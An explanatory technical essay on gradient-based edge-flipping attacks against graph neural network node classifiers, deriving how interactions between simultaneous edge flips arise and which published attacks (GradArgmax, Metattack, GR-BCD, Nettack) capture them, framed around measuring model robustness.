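# Why gradient-based edge-flipping attacks on graph neural networks miss interactions between simultaneous edge changes

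## How edge-flipping attacks on node classifiers are posed

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. GNNs are often used for node classification, which means predicting a label for every node when only a few are labelled. An edge-flipping attack tries to make the network mislabel nodes by adding or removing a few edges. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graphs with node features. Most attacks since then have used gradients to choose flips, scoring each possible flip from the slope of a loss as though nothing else in the graph would change. Flips made together can have a different effect from the same flips made separately, so this method can miss effective combinations.

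Most researchers who build these attacks want to measure a model's robustness. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that any attack gives an upper bound on that robustness. If someone finds 50 flips that reduce accuracy to 60%, the worst-case accuracy under 50 flips is at most 60%, but may be lower. A weak attack leaves the bound high, so the model looks more robust than it is. Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven of 49 published defences, and they designed attacks around how each one works. Most of the seven then did no better than an undefended network, or only slightly better. Even an attacker with full knowledge of the model will overestimate its robustness if they choose flips badly.

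### Node classification and the graph convolutional network

In a citation graph, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. A node's features record which words occur in the paper, and its label is the paper's subfield. For example, an unlabelled paper might contain the words "inference" and "learning", which are common in several subfields, while three of the four papers linked to it are about probabilistic models. The words don't settle the label, but the links make "probabilistic models" a good guess. Replacing two of those three links with links to papers on neural networks makes "neural networks" the better guess, even though the paper's words haven't changed.

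Edges help node classifiers a great deal on real data, and the attacker exploits this reliance on them. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) introduced Ogbn-Arxiv, a large citation graph of computer science preprints, and reported test accuracy of 55.5% for a network that ignores the edges and 71.7% for a graph convolutional network (GCN).

The GCN is the standard model in this literature. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, define the two-layer version as

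Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ ), where Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2)

- A is the adjacency matrix: A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 if not.
- I is the identity matrix. Adding it gives each node an edge to itself, so that its own features count too.
- D̃ is a diagonal matrix of degrees. Its entry d̃_i is the number of neighbours of node i, plus one for the self-edge.
- X holds the features, one row per node.
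- W₀ and W₁ are the weights that training adjusts. Kipf and Welling fit them on 20 labelled papers per class.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax turns each node's scores, its logits, into probabilities, and row i of Z holds those probabilities for node i.

The graph enters the model only through Â, whose entry for two nodes is 1/√(d̃_i d̃_j) if they are linked and zero if they are not. A paper with three links therefore receives the features of a neighbour with eight links at weight 1/√(4 × 9), or about 0.17, and those of a neighbour with no other links at weight 1/√(4 × 2), or about 0.35. Flipping an edge adds or removes one term in a sum, but it also changes the degree of both endpoints and so the weights on all their other edges, which is one source of interaction between flips.

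Each multiplication by Â carries information one step along the edges, so a two-layer network's prediction for a node v depends only on nodes at most two steps away, which form v's receptive field. If both endpoints of an edge lie outside this field, flipping that edge alone doesn't change the prediction for v, but a second flip can bring the edge into range. If one endpoint is two steps away and the other is further, the flip affects the prediction only through the nearer endpoint's degree. Models with more propagation steps have wider receptive fields. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a search-based attack of the same name, includes a network with ten propagation steps among its targets.

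### The optimisation problem

Let P be a symmetric table of zeros and ones, the same size as A and with zeros on the diagonal. A one at P_ij means "flip the pair i, j". The attacked graph is A ⊕ P, where ⊕ is exclusive or, entry by entry: A keeps its value where P is 0 and switches to the other value where P is 1. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, like Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, pose the attack in essentially this form:

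maximise L( f(X, A ⊕ P), y ) over P, subject to Σ_{i<j} P_ij ≤ δ

Here f is the trained network, y the true labels, L the attacker's loss and δ the budget, the largest number of flips allowed.

Papers usually give the budget as a share ε of the edges, but the same percentage can mean quite different numbers of flips. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) equates 5% on the citation graph CoraML with 798 changes, which is 399 edges because the figure counts both A_ij and A_ji. Akhondzadeh and colleagues take the share only from edges that touch the attacked nodes. If those nodes are a random tenth of CoraML, the size of their test set, there are about 1,500 such edges and 5% is roughly 76 flips.

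Some researchers add further constraints. Zügner and colleagues reject flips that would noticeably change the distribution of node degrees. Gosch and colleagues limit the changes at each node, because 798 changes, over a hundred times the average degree of 5.68, are enough to replace a node's whole neighbourhood.

Even with these limits, the number of choices is enormous. CoraML has 2,810 nodes, so it has 2,810 × 2,809 / 2 = 3,946,645 node pairs, each a possible flip. There are about 7.8 trillion ways to choose two of them, about 10¹⁹ ways to choose three, and about 10³⁹⁰ ways to choose 76. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gives the general growth rate as n^(2δ) for n nodes and rules out exhaustive search. The usual datasets compare as follows.

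| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Node pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 3.9 million |
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 4,732 | 6 | 5.5 million |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 194 million |
| Ogbn-Arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 (directed) | 40 | 14.3 billion |

All four are citation graphs, Pubmed of biomedical papers and the others of computer science papers. Readers comparing results across studies can confuse CoraML with Cora, a different graph with 2,708 nodes. They can also miss that Citeseer has several versions. Zügner and colleagues, for example, keep only its largest connected component, which has 2,110 nodes.

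### Threat models and evaluation

The optimisation problem does not specify when the attack happens, which nodes it targets or what the attacker knows. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) classifies threats by these dimensions. Attackers may also change node features instead of edges, which *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) classifies as a separate family of attacks.

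A targeted, or local, attack aims to change the label of a single node. A global attack aims to lower accuracy over many nodes with one shared budget, so the attacker must also choose which nodes to attack. Success rates for targeted attacks depend heavily on the choice of targets. Zügner and colleagues used the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest and twenty random ones. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that this selection includes too few high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack, and so overstates how well the attacks work.

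In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph and then stays fixed while the attacker changes its input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. The loss then depends on P both directly and through the weights the model learns from A ⊕ P, which makes poisoning the harder problem.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and everything else. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, so it trains a substitute and attacks that. A black-box attacker can only query the model for predictions. Papers differ on whether a black-box attacker may also have labels. Ngo and colleagues assume it does not, whereas Akhondzadeh and colleagues call their search black-box although it computes accuracy from the true labels.

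Evaluation can be transductive, where the model trains on the full graph, including the test nodes but not their labels, or inductive, where the test nodes are absent during training. Gosch and colleagues showed that, in transductive evaluation of evasion attacks, a model can achieve perfect robustness without losing accuracy by storing the clean graph and using it in place of whatever graph it receives at test time. They also came close to this in practice with a flexible GNN whose accuracy hardly changed under severe attack because it had memorised its training labels. For this reason, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report their main results in the inductive setting.

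### What the attacker maximises

A global attack aims to lower accuracy, the share of attacked nodes that the model labels correctly. Accuracy changes only when a node's predicted label changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Search methods can still use accuracy directly, but gradient methods need a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The choice of surrogate matters more than one might expect.

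Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Geisler and colleagues often saw attacks on large graphs raise the average cross-entropy without lowering accuracy. This can happen when an attack lowers the true-class probability of nodes that are already misclassified. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 for such a node adds 2.3 to its cross-entropy. Lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 for a correctly classified node adds only 0.04, even though, with two classes, only this second change alters the predicted label.

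The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means misclassification. Lowering the margin is a sensible aim for one target node, but Mujkanovic and colleagues note that averaging it over many nodes has the same defect as cross-entropy, since the attacker can keep lowering margins that are already negative. Geisler and colleagues therefore proposed the tanh-margin, the hyperbolic tangent of the negated margin, computed on the logits. This function is steepest where a node is about to change label and levels off on either side. For the two nodes above, the move from 0.51 to 0.49 now adds more to the loss (0.08) than the move from 0.10 to 0.01 (0.02). Targeted attacks need a graded loss like this even when they use search, because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1 and can't show whether the attack is getting closer.

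### The structural gradient

Nobody can try 10³⁹⁰ sets of flips, so attackers look for a cheap guide. The GCN formula still makes sense when the entries of A are fractions. One can therefore treat A_ij as a continuous edge weight and ask how fast the loss changes as that weight moves. The derivatives ∂L/∂A_ij for all pairs together form the structural gradient. (In an undirected graph A_ij and A_ji move together, and the derivative covers both.)

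Adding an absent edge raises A_ij by 1, and removing a present edge lowers it by 1. The factor 1 − 2A_ij equals +1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one, which gives the first-order score

s_ij = (1 − 2A_ij) · ∂L/∂A_ij

as an estimate of how much the loss rises if the attacker flips the pair. A derivative of −0.3 on an existing edge, for instance, yields a score of +0.3: a heavier edge would lower the loss, so removing it should raise the loss. Zügner and Günnemann rank flips by this score in their poisoning attack, with a derivative that also runs through the training of the model.

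Attackers use gradients because they are fast to compute. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training, yields the derivatives for every node pair in one backward pass, which takes a small multiple of the time needed for one prediction. Measuring the effect of each possible flip separately on CoraML would take 3,946,645 predictions, and the attacker would have to repeat the process after making each flip. However, the gradient takes a lot of memory because it has an entry for every pair, even when the graph has few edges. According to Geisler and colleagues, an attack on Pubmed with a dense adjacency matrix needs around 20 GB. On Ogbn-Arxiv, one dense matrix of 32-bit numbers would fill about 115 GB, so attacks on large graphs compute the gradient for one block of pairs at a time.

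With the scores in hand, an attacker can approximate the loss for any set of flips:

L(A ⊕ P) ≈ L(A) + Σ_{i<j} P_ij s_ij

Under this approximation, the δ pairs with the highest positive scores form an optimal set, so the combinatorial problem reduces to sorting. But each s_ij is a slope measured at the current graph and extrapolated over a full step from 0 to 1 or back, and the sum has no term that depends on two flips at once.

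## Where interactions between edge flips come from: a derivation

The first-order approximation gives each flip one number and adds the numbers up. What it leaves out for a pair of flips e and f depends on the loss on four graphs: the original graph, the graph with only e flipped, the graph with only f flipped, and the graph with both. The interaction of e and f is

I(e, f) = L(both) − L(e) − L(f) + L(neither)

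which equals the joint effect of the pair minus the sum of the two single-flip effects. Suppose e alone raises the loss by 0.2 and f alone raises it by 0.3. If the pair raises it by 0.5, the interaction is zero and the attacker loses nothing by scoring the flips separately. If the pair raises it by 0.9, the interaction is +0.4. If the pair lowers the loss by 0.1, the interaction is −0.6, and the pair does the opposite of what each flip does alone. A reversal like this needs an interaction that has the opposite sign and outweighs the two single-flip effects together, so interactions can be common in a graph where reversals are rare.

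Researchers who explain model predictions use the same quantity. *Faith-Shap* (2022) applies it to the input features of any model, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applies it to connections inside a neural network. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) apply it to pairs of nodes and read a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. They define it relative to whichever other nodes are already present. Similarly, the interaction of flips e and f must be defined relative to the flips already made, because a third flip can change it.

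### The loss as a polynomial in the flips

Let z_e be 1 if the attacker makes flip e and 0 if not, and write α_e for the single-flip effect of e. With only two possible flips, the loss is exactly

L = L(neither) + α_e z_e + α_f z_f + I(e, f) z_e z_f

as one can check by setting each z to 0 or 1. The product z_e z_f is 1 only when the attacker makes both flips, so the interaction enters only then.

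The same construction works for any number of flips. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, recall that every function of 0/1 variables equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable has a power above one:

L(z) = L(0) + Σ α_e z_e + Σ α_ef z_e z_f + Σ α_efg z_e z_f z_g + …

The sums run over single flips, pairs, triples and so on. The coefficient of a set S of flips is

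α_S = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) L(T)

where L(T) is the loss after the attacker makes the flips in T and no others. For a single flip this formula gives the single-flip effect, and for a pair it gives the interaction. For a triple it gives whatever part of the joint effect the three single-flip effects and the three pairwise interactions don't account for. The polynomial always exists because one can build it from the smallest sets upwards: each new set adds one unknown coefficient and one known value of the loss.

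The expansion does not require the loss to be smooth, so it holds for accuracy as well as cross-entropy. If the attacker makes at most δ flips, every product of more than δ indicators is zero, so only terms up to order δ matter.

A first-order score keeps only the terms with a single z. For 76 flips, roughly a 5% budget on the test nodes of CoraML, it keeps 76 terms and drops 2,850 pair terms and 70,300 triple terms. Weak interactions can matter when there are enough of them, even if many pairs don't interact at all. If every single-flip effect were +1 and every pair had an interaction of about −0.027, the pair interactions would cancel the entire gain from the single flips.

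### Curvature error and missing interactions

The first-order approximation departs from this polynomial in two places. It drops all the products, and it also replaces the single-flip effect α_e with the slope s_e at the current graph. Subtracting the predicted change from the actual one gives

actual − predicted = Σ (α_e − s_e) z_e + Σ α_ef z_e z_f + higher-order terms

The differences α_e − s_e are curvature errors, which exist even when the attacker flips only one edge. The remaining terms are missing interactions, which appear only when the attacker flips at least two edges.

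Curvature error arises because the slope changes as an edge goes from 0 to 1. The exact effect of adding the edge is the integral of the slope over that interval, but most attackers take the slope at one end and assume it stays constant. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, treat this as an integration error and average the gradient at several intermediate values for each edge on a short list of candidates. With enough intermediate values, this removes the curvature error. It doesn't recover the interactions, because each edge moves from 0 to 1 while the attacker's other candidates stay fixed.

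Liu and colleagues move batches of candidates at once to save time. They acknowledge that in a two-layer network the state of one edge affects the gradient of another when the two share a node, but they expect candidates picked from all node pairs to share nodes very rarely. That assumption may be reasonable for the untargeted attacks they study, but it would be a poor one for an attack on a single node, where the strongest candidates often all end at that node.

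Akhondzadeh and colleagues list the two errors as separate objections to gradient attacks, and the distinction also applies to other work. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which presents an attack on the confidence of GNNs, uses a first-order estimate to predict whether flipping a given edge will change a node's label. Only curvature can make this estimate wrong, because it covers one edge at a time. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) estimates the effect of a set of edits by summing a gradient for each edited edge, so both errors can affect its estimate.

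Curvature error and interactions are easy to confuse because both come from second derivatives in a Taylor expansion of the loss. Curvature error comes from the second derivative with respect to a single edge weight, while an interaction comes from the mixed derivative with respect to two edge weights. Both can be seen in full in a small enough network.

### A score that one can compute by hand

Zügner and colleagues plan their attacks on a simplified two-layer GCN without the ReLU, whose scores are Â²XW for a single weight matrix W. If there are only two classes, all that matters is the wrong-class score minus the right-class score. Each node i then contributes through one number, x_i, which is positive when the node's own features favour the wrong class. Leaving out the degree weights as well, so that A + I takes the place of Â, gives the score of a target node t:

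s = [(A + I)² x]_t

The network misclassifies t when s is positive, so the attacker wants to raise s, and s takes the place of the loss.

The matrix (A + I)² counts two-step walks, where staying at a node also counts as a step. The score therefore sums x_i over all two-step walks from t to a node i. Both examples below use three nodes, t, u and w, and two possible flips. The variable a is 1 if an edge joins t and u, and b is 1 if an edge joins u and w.

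**Example 1.** The attacker controls only u, so both flips must touch u. (Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack, because the attacker can't edit the target directly.) The values are x_t = −1, x_u = 0 and x_w = 3, and the graph has no edges at first. Staying at t for both steps contributes −1. The walk from t to u and back contributes −a², and the walk from t through u to w contributes 3ab. Walks that end at u contribute nothing, so

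s = −1 − a² + 3ab

With neither edge, the score is −1 and the network labels t correctly. Adding only t–u lowers the score to −2, because t receives its own correct-class value a second time through u. Adding only u–w leaves the score at −1, because no path leads from w to t. Adding both edges creates that path and raises the score to +1, which changes the label.

The derivatives are −2a + 3b for t–u and 3a for u–w, and both are zero at the original graph, so an attacker using gradients has no reason to choose either flip. Measuring each flip exactly makes the pair look even less promising, because t–u alone hurts the attack and u–w alone has no effect. All of the gain comes from the interaction, which is 1 − (−2) − (−1) + (−1) = +3.

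The restriction to u matters because an attacker who could join t directly to w would raise the score to +4 with one flip and wouldn't need the pair.

**Example 2.** This time an edge already joins t and w, and the values are x_t = −1, x_u = 1 and x_w = −3. A constant of 7.5, which could be a bias term, brings the score close to the decision boundary. Counting walks again gives

s = −0.5 + 2a − a² + b − 3ab

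With no flips, the score is −0.5 and the network labels t correctly. Adding t–u brings in u's wrong-class value and raises the score to +0.5. Adding u–w instead brings in the same value along the walk from t through w to u and also raises the score to +0.5, so either flip alone is a successful attack. Adding both also creates the walk from t through u to w, which adds w's strong right-class value again. The score falls to −1.5, and the network labels t correctly by a wider margin than before the attack. Yet both gradients at the original graph are positive, 2 for t–u and 1 for u–w.

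| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither flip | −1 | −0.5 |
| Score with t–u only | −2 | +0.5 |
| Score with u–w only | −1 | +0.5 |
| Score with both | +1 | −1.5 |
| Change predicted by adding gradients | 0 | +3 |
| Change predicted by adding single-flip effects | −1 | +2 |
| Actual change from both flips | +2 | −1 |

In each example the curvature error is −1 and comes entirely from the term −a². The interaction equals x_w, the value that travels along the new path, which is +3 in Example 1 and −3 in Example 2. Removing the curvature error would improve the prediction in Example 2 from +3 to +2, which still has the wrong sign. In Example 1 it would move the prediction from 0 to −1, further from the true value of +2.

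Changing how the score treats fractional edges can also remove curvature error. Since a² = a whenever a is 0 or 1, the formula −1 − a + 3ab agrees with Example 1 on every actual graph. This is the polynomial from the expansion above, and Marichal and Mathonet describe how to extend it to fractional values, where its derivatives equal exact differences. At the original graph, its slopes are −1 in a and 0 in b, which are the true single-flip effects. These slopes still omit the interaction, because the term 3ab has zero slope in both a and b when a = b = 0.

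### Why even a linear network has products of edges

The simplified network is linear in the node features, so it may seem odd that its score is not linear in the edges. The reason is that the network uses the same edges in every layer. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, make this precise by giving each layer its own copy of every edge. In Example 1, with subscripts for the layer, the score becomes

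s = −1 − a₁a₂ + 3b₁a₂

which is linear in each copy taken separately. He and colleagues prove that for a linear GNN of this kind, the gradient with respect to one layer's copy of an edge equals the exact effect of removing that copy. Removing several edges from the same layer changes the output by exactly the sum of their separate effects. An attacker who edits the graph can't do this, since a flip changes the edge in all layers at once. In the linear network, then, curvature error is an interaction too: it is the interaction between two copies of the same edge.

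A linear network with one layer and no degree weights has neither kind of error, but the products get longer with more layers. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) argue in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that a first-order analysis is unsuitable for GNNs because their layers multiply the graph's entries together. They prove that for a broad class of networks with T layers, including ReLU networks without bias terms, the output splits into contributions from groups of T edges, which can include self-edges and repeated edges. So a two-layer network without degree weights has no interactions among more than two edges, as long as no ReLU changes state. A network with ten propagation steps can have interactions among ten edges.

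### Sources of interaction in a full GCN

A real GCN also has a product term like 3ab, with a different coefficient, and this term affects removals as well as additions. Suppose that both edges of a path are present and the path adds 3 to the score. Removing either edge lowers the score by 3, and so does removing both, so adding the single-flip effects counts the loss twice and the interaction is +3. If only the first edge is present, adding the second raises the score by 3, but not if the attacker also removes the first, so the interaction is −3. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on whether each edge is added or removed, as well as on the value at the far end of the path.

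#### Degree normalisation

A GCN divides each neighbour's contribution by a quantity that grows with degree, so every added edge dilutes the others. The effect is clearest with a plain mean. Suppose the score of t is the average of its own value and its neighbours' values, and that t and its three neighbours all have the value −1. If the attacker adds k neighbours with the value +1, the score becomes (k − 4)/(k + 4).

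| Neighbours added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | −1 | −0.60 | −0.33 | −0.14 | 0 | +0.11 |
| Prediction from single-flip effects | −1 | −0.60 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +1.00 |
| Prediction from gradients | −1 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +1.50 |

The gradient of each addition is 0.5 and its exact single-flip effect is 0.4, so the curvature error is −0.1. Each pair of additions has an interaction of −0.13, and each triple adds +0.06. An attacker who sums the exact single-flip effects expects three flips to change the label, but it changes only at the fifth.

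Since all the additions here are equally good, this mistake wouldn't make the attacker choose the wrong edges at t. It would matter for an attacker who splits one budget across many targets and has to judge how many flips each target needs.

Dilution can also make the effect of two flips together larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the same graph, removing one of the original neighbours changes nothing, because the mean of the remaining values is still −1. Adding one neighbour with the value +1 raises the score by 0.4. Doing both raises it by 0.5, so the removal is useful only when combined with the addition.

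In the GCN itself, a two-step path from t through k to w has the weight

1 / ( √d̃_t · d̃_k · √d̃_w )

The path's weight is inversely proportional to the middle node's degree and to the square roots of the end nodes' degrees. If each of the three nodes has three neighbours, so that every d̃ is 4, the weight is 1/16. Adding an edge at k reduces it by 20%, to 1/20, while adding one at t reduces it by about 11%. Either flip also rescales every other path through the same node, including paths that the attacker's other flips create.

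Zügner and colleagues derive an exact formula for how each entry of Â² changes after one flip. The formula depends on the degrees of both endpoints before and after the flip and on which neighbouring edges are present, so the effect of a flip depends on the flips already made. In the same simplified network, once the competing class is fixed, each feature entry acts independently and its gradient gives the exact effect of changing it.

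#### ReLU switching

A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so two edge flips can together activate a hidden unit that neither activates alone. Suppose a hidden unit at node u has an input of −3 and each of two new neighbours would add 2. The output is 0 with either neighbour alone and 1 with both. The gradient for each edge is also zero, because a small change in the input leaves the unit off. He et al. point out that inactive units in non-linear networks have vanishing gradients, which hide the effect an edge would have if the unit were active.

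The two flips in this case are separate edges into u and don't form a path. In the simplified network of Examples 1 and 2, their effects on a neighbour t would just add. ReLU thus creates interactions between edges that meet at a node, even without dilution. It can also make flips redundant. If the unit's output is 1 and each flip would lower its input by 2, the first flip switches the unit off and the second has no further effect on its output.

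#### The maximum over classes and the threshold in accuracy

Some interactions arise after the network has computed its scores. With more than two classes, the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong class. Suppose the right class leads two wrong classes, B and C, by 1 each. One flip raises B by 0.6 and another raises C by 0.6. Each flip alone cuts the margin to 0.4, and both together also cut it to 0.4, because neither wrong class gains more than 0.6. Two flips that each raise B by 0.6 would raise it by 1.2 in total and change the label. Attackers who score flips separately can't tell these pairs apart, since each flip alone reduces the margin by the same amount.

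Accuracy adds another threshold, so two flips can interact even when their effects on the scores simply add up. This happens with the pair of flips that both raise B, where neither flip changes the label alone but the two together do. If L counts misclassified nodes, each single-flip effect is 0 and the interaction is +1. In Example 2, where each flip alone causes an error but the pair causes none, the interaction with the same L is −2.

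These threshold interactions hinder an attacker less than the one in Example 1. An attacker who follows the margin sees progress after the first flip that raises B and can build on it, whereas in Example 1 neither flip alone makes progress on the margin. A claim that interactions matter for an attack therefore needs to specify the loss, because a pair of flips can interact strongly in accuracy and not at all in the margin.

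### Which pairs can interact

Two flips e and f can interact in their effect on the output of a single node t only if f changes that output either on the original graph or after e. Otherwise, L(both) = L(e) and L(f) = L(neither), so the interaction is zero. The same holds with e and f exchanged. Each flip must therefore be within the receptive field of t, either on the original graph or after the other flip. In Example 1, u–w is out of range on the original graph, and flipping t–u brings it into range. An attacker who discards every flip outside the original receptive field would discard u–w and miss the only successful attack.

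Muschalik and colleagues prove a related result for node masking, which replaces some nodes' features with a neutral baseline and keeps the edges fixed. If a set of nodes doesn't fit inside a given node's receptive field, its interaction in that node's representation is zero. If the network predicts a property of the whole graph by summing or averaging node representations and applying a linear layer, a set can interact only if it fits inside at least one node's receptive field. For one molecule with 30 atoms, this reduces the number of predictions needed to compute all interactions exactly from about a billion to 7,693. The result doesn't apply directly to edge flips because they change the receptive fields, but the same reasoning works if we also count the nodes that come into range after a flip.

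Global attacks usually maximise a sum over nodes, such as the number of errors or the total tanh-margin. The interaction of two flips is then the sum of their interactions at each attacked node:

I(e, f) = Σ_v I_v(e, f)

If no attacked node responds to both flips, every term is zero and the two effects add. This holds for most randomly chosen pairs on a large graph, but much less often for the flips an attacker would want to combine against one node. Flipping any two edges that end at t changes its degree, so the flips generally interact through normalisation, whatever nodes are at the other ends. This is why Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for reversals among pairs of flips that share a node. The terms in the sum can differ in sign, so a pair that works well against one node may undo its own effect at another.

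Flips that are far apart still count toward the same budget, but the budget constrains the attacker and doesn't appear in the loss. If all interactions were zero, ranking flips by their exact single-flip effects would solve the global problem.

Flips that are far apart can still interact when the objective doesn't split into a sum over nodes. Muschalik and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN to classify molecules and replaced its linear output layer with a small non-linear network. Accuracy stayed about the same, but interactions appeared between atoms that share no receptive field. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attack conformal prediction, whose objective also doesn't split this way. It gives each node a set of plausible labels, using a threshold computed from the scores of many other nodes. A flip that moves the threshold can change the effect of a distant flip. In poisoning attacks, distant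 flips can interact through the model's weights, since any flip that affects training can change predictions everywhere.

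## What each gradient attack computes, and which interactions it sees

Gradient attacks differ mainly in where they take the gradient. A single gradient taken on the clean graph contains no interactions between edge changes. Most published attacks repeatedly recompute the gradient as they change the graph, so later gradients can include some of these interactions.

We can test the attacks on the two worked examples. In each, the attacker has two possible flips, adding t–u (a = 1) and adding u–w (b = 1). In Example 1, the score is −1 − a² + 3ab, which is positive only if the attacker makes both flips. In Example 2, the score is −0.5 + 2a − a² + b − 3ab, which is positive if the attacker makes either flip alone but negative if it makes both or neither. The attacker has a budget of two flips and, unless stated otherwise, need not use all of it.

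### One ranking on the clean graph

The simplest attack uses a single backward pass to compute the first-order score of every node pair on the clean graph, then flips the δ pairs with the highest positive scores. In Example 2 the scores are 2 and 1, so the attacker makes both flips and ends at −1.5, which is worse than not attacking. In Example 1 both scores are zero, so the attacker makes no flips.

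*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* notes that a single-step gradient method from 2014 remains a common baseline for attacks on node features. The method is easier to justify for features than for edges because feature changes don't interact in the linearised GCN of Zügner and colleagues when the competing class is fixed.

### A new gradient after every flip

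Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, describe an early gradient attack called GradArgmax. The attacker computes the structural gradient and looks for the m pairs that maximise

Σ |∂L/∂A_uv|

where the sum runs over the chosen pairs. The objective has one term per edge and none for two edges together. Dai and colleagues solve it greedily, changing the graph one edge at a time: they add an edge if its derivative is positive and delete it if the derivative is negative.

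In the node classification tests of GradArgmax, the attacker could delete only one edge, within two steps of the target, so interactions between edge changes couldn't arise. GradArgmax reduced accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.3%, and trying every permitted deletion reduced it to 70.7%. The gradient therefore found nearly every successful deletion, and interactions can't explain the remaining 0.6-point gap.

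Metattack, the poisoning attack of Zügner and Günnemann, repeats a longer cycle for each flip:

1. Train a linearised two-layer GCN on the current graph.
2. Differentiate the attack loss with respect to the graph, going back through every training step. The result is the meta-gradient.
3. Use it in the first-order score, and flip the highest-scoring pair that satisfies the constraints.
4. Return to step 1 with the changed graph.

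The attacker doesn't have the test labels, so the attack loss uses either the training labels or labels that the substitute model predicts for the other nodes. Zügner and Günnemann compare the meta-gradient with a version that takes less computation because it treats the trained weights as fixed, which omits an edge's effect on training.

The polynomial expansion of the loss shows which interactions such a procedure includes. Once the attacker has made the flips in a set T, the exact effect of a further flip f is

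α_f + Σ α_ef + Σ α_efg + …

where e and g run over flips in T only. A gradient taken on the changed graph approximates this whole sum, with some curvature error. So it includes interactions of every order between f and the flips already made. It includes nothing about flips that the attacker hasn't made yet, even if the attacker will make them one step later. For Metattack, retraining extends this to interactions that pass through the model's weights.

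Recomputing is enough in Example 2. The attacker adds t–u, whose slope is 2, and recomputes. The slope of u–w has changed from 1 to −2, so the attacker stops at +0.5. In Example 1, recomputing doesn't help because the attacker never makes a first flip. Adding u–w would raise the slope of t–u from 0 to 3, but the attacker has no reason to add u–w based on the scores.

Metattack as published spends its whole budget, making the highest-scoring flip at every step even if the score isn't positive. With only two candidates and a budget of two flips, it solves Example 1 because it has to make both. Adding one unrelated candidate that raises the score by 0.1 prevents this, because the attacker makes that flip first and has only one left for the pair. On a graph as large as CoraML, a greedy attacker is unlikely to run out of such small gains.

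Recomputing the gradient after every flip is slow, so Geisler and colleagues flip in batches. Their greedy attack, GR-BCD, spreads the budget evenly over a fixed number of rounds and in each round flips the node pairs with the largest gradients. Each round therefore uses a single ranking, and if both flips of Example 2 fall into one round, the attacker makes both. If an attacker makes 76 flips in four rounds of 19, 684 of the 2,850 pairs of flips fall within a single round, and the scores omit the interactions in those pairs. With 19 rounds of four, only 114 pairs do. Geisler and colleagues consider it a more serious drawback that the attack rarely undoes a flip.

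Other greedy attacks change only the loss. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, trace cross-entropy's bias toward misclassified nodes to how it weights each node's gradient, by one over the model's confidence in that node's label. They remove this weight, flip one edge, retrain and repeat. This uses the budget on better targets but treats interactions the same way Metattack does. Greedy attacks are still in use, and *The Confidence Trap* describes the widely used Fast Gradient Attack as computing one gradient, flipping one edge and updating the graph, repeated a fixed number of times.

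### Exact scores and averaged gradients

Nettack, Zügner and colleagues' attack on a single node, scores edge flips directly instead of using a gradient. It trains a linearised GCN as a substitute for the model under attack. For each permitted flip, it computes the target node's highest wrong-class score minus its original-class score after that flip. It makes the flip with the largest difference, updates the graph and scores the flips again. This is fast because the exact update formula for Â² computes each entry in constant time.

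Nettack's exact scores remove the curvature error completely on the linearised network, but they are still approximations for the real target, which usually has a ReLU. Using exact scores instead of gradients can change which flip the attacker chooses. In Example 2 the slopes are 2 for t–u and 1 for u–w, but each flip raises the score by 1, so Nettack's scores would tie. If flipping u–w raised the score by 1.2 instead, an attacker using gradients would still choose t–u, while one using exact scores would correctly choose u–w.

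Exact scoring gives a greedy attacker no more information about later flips. In Example 1, the exact effects are −1 for t–u and 0 for u–w, so an attacker who requires each flip to help still makes no flips. Looking one flip further ahead takes much more computation. If every flip must touch the target, CoraML has 2,809 candidate flips at each step and 3,943,836 possible pairs.

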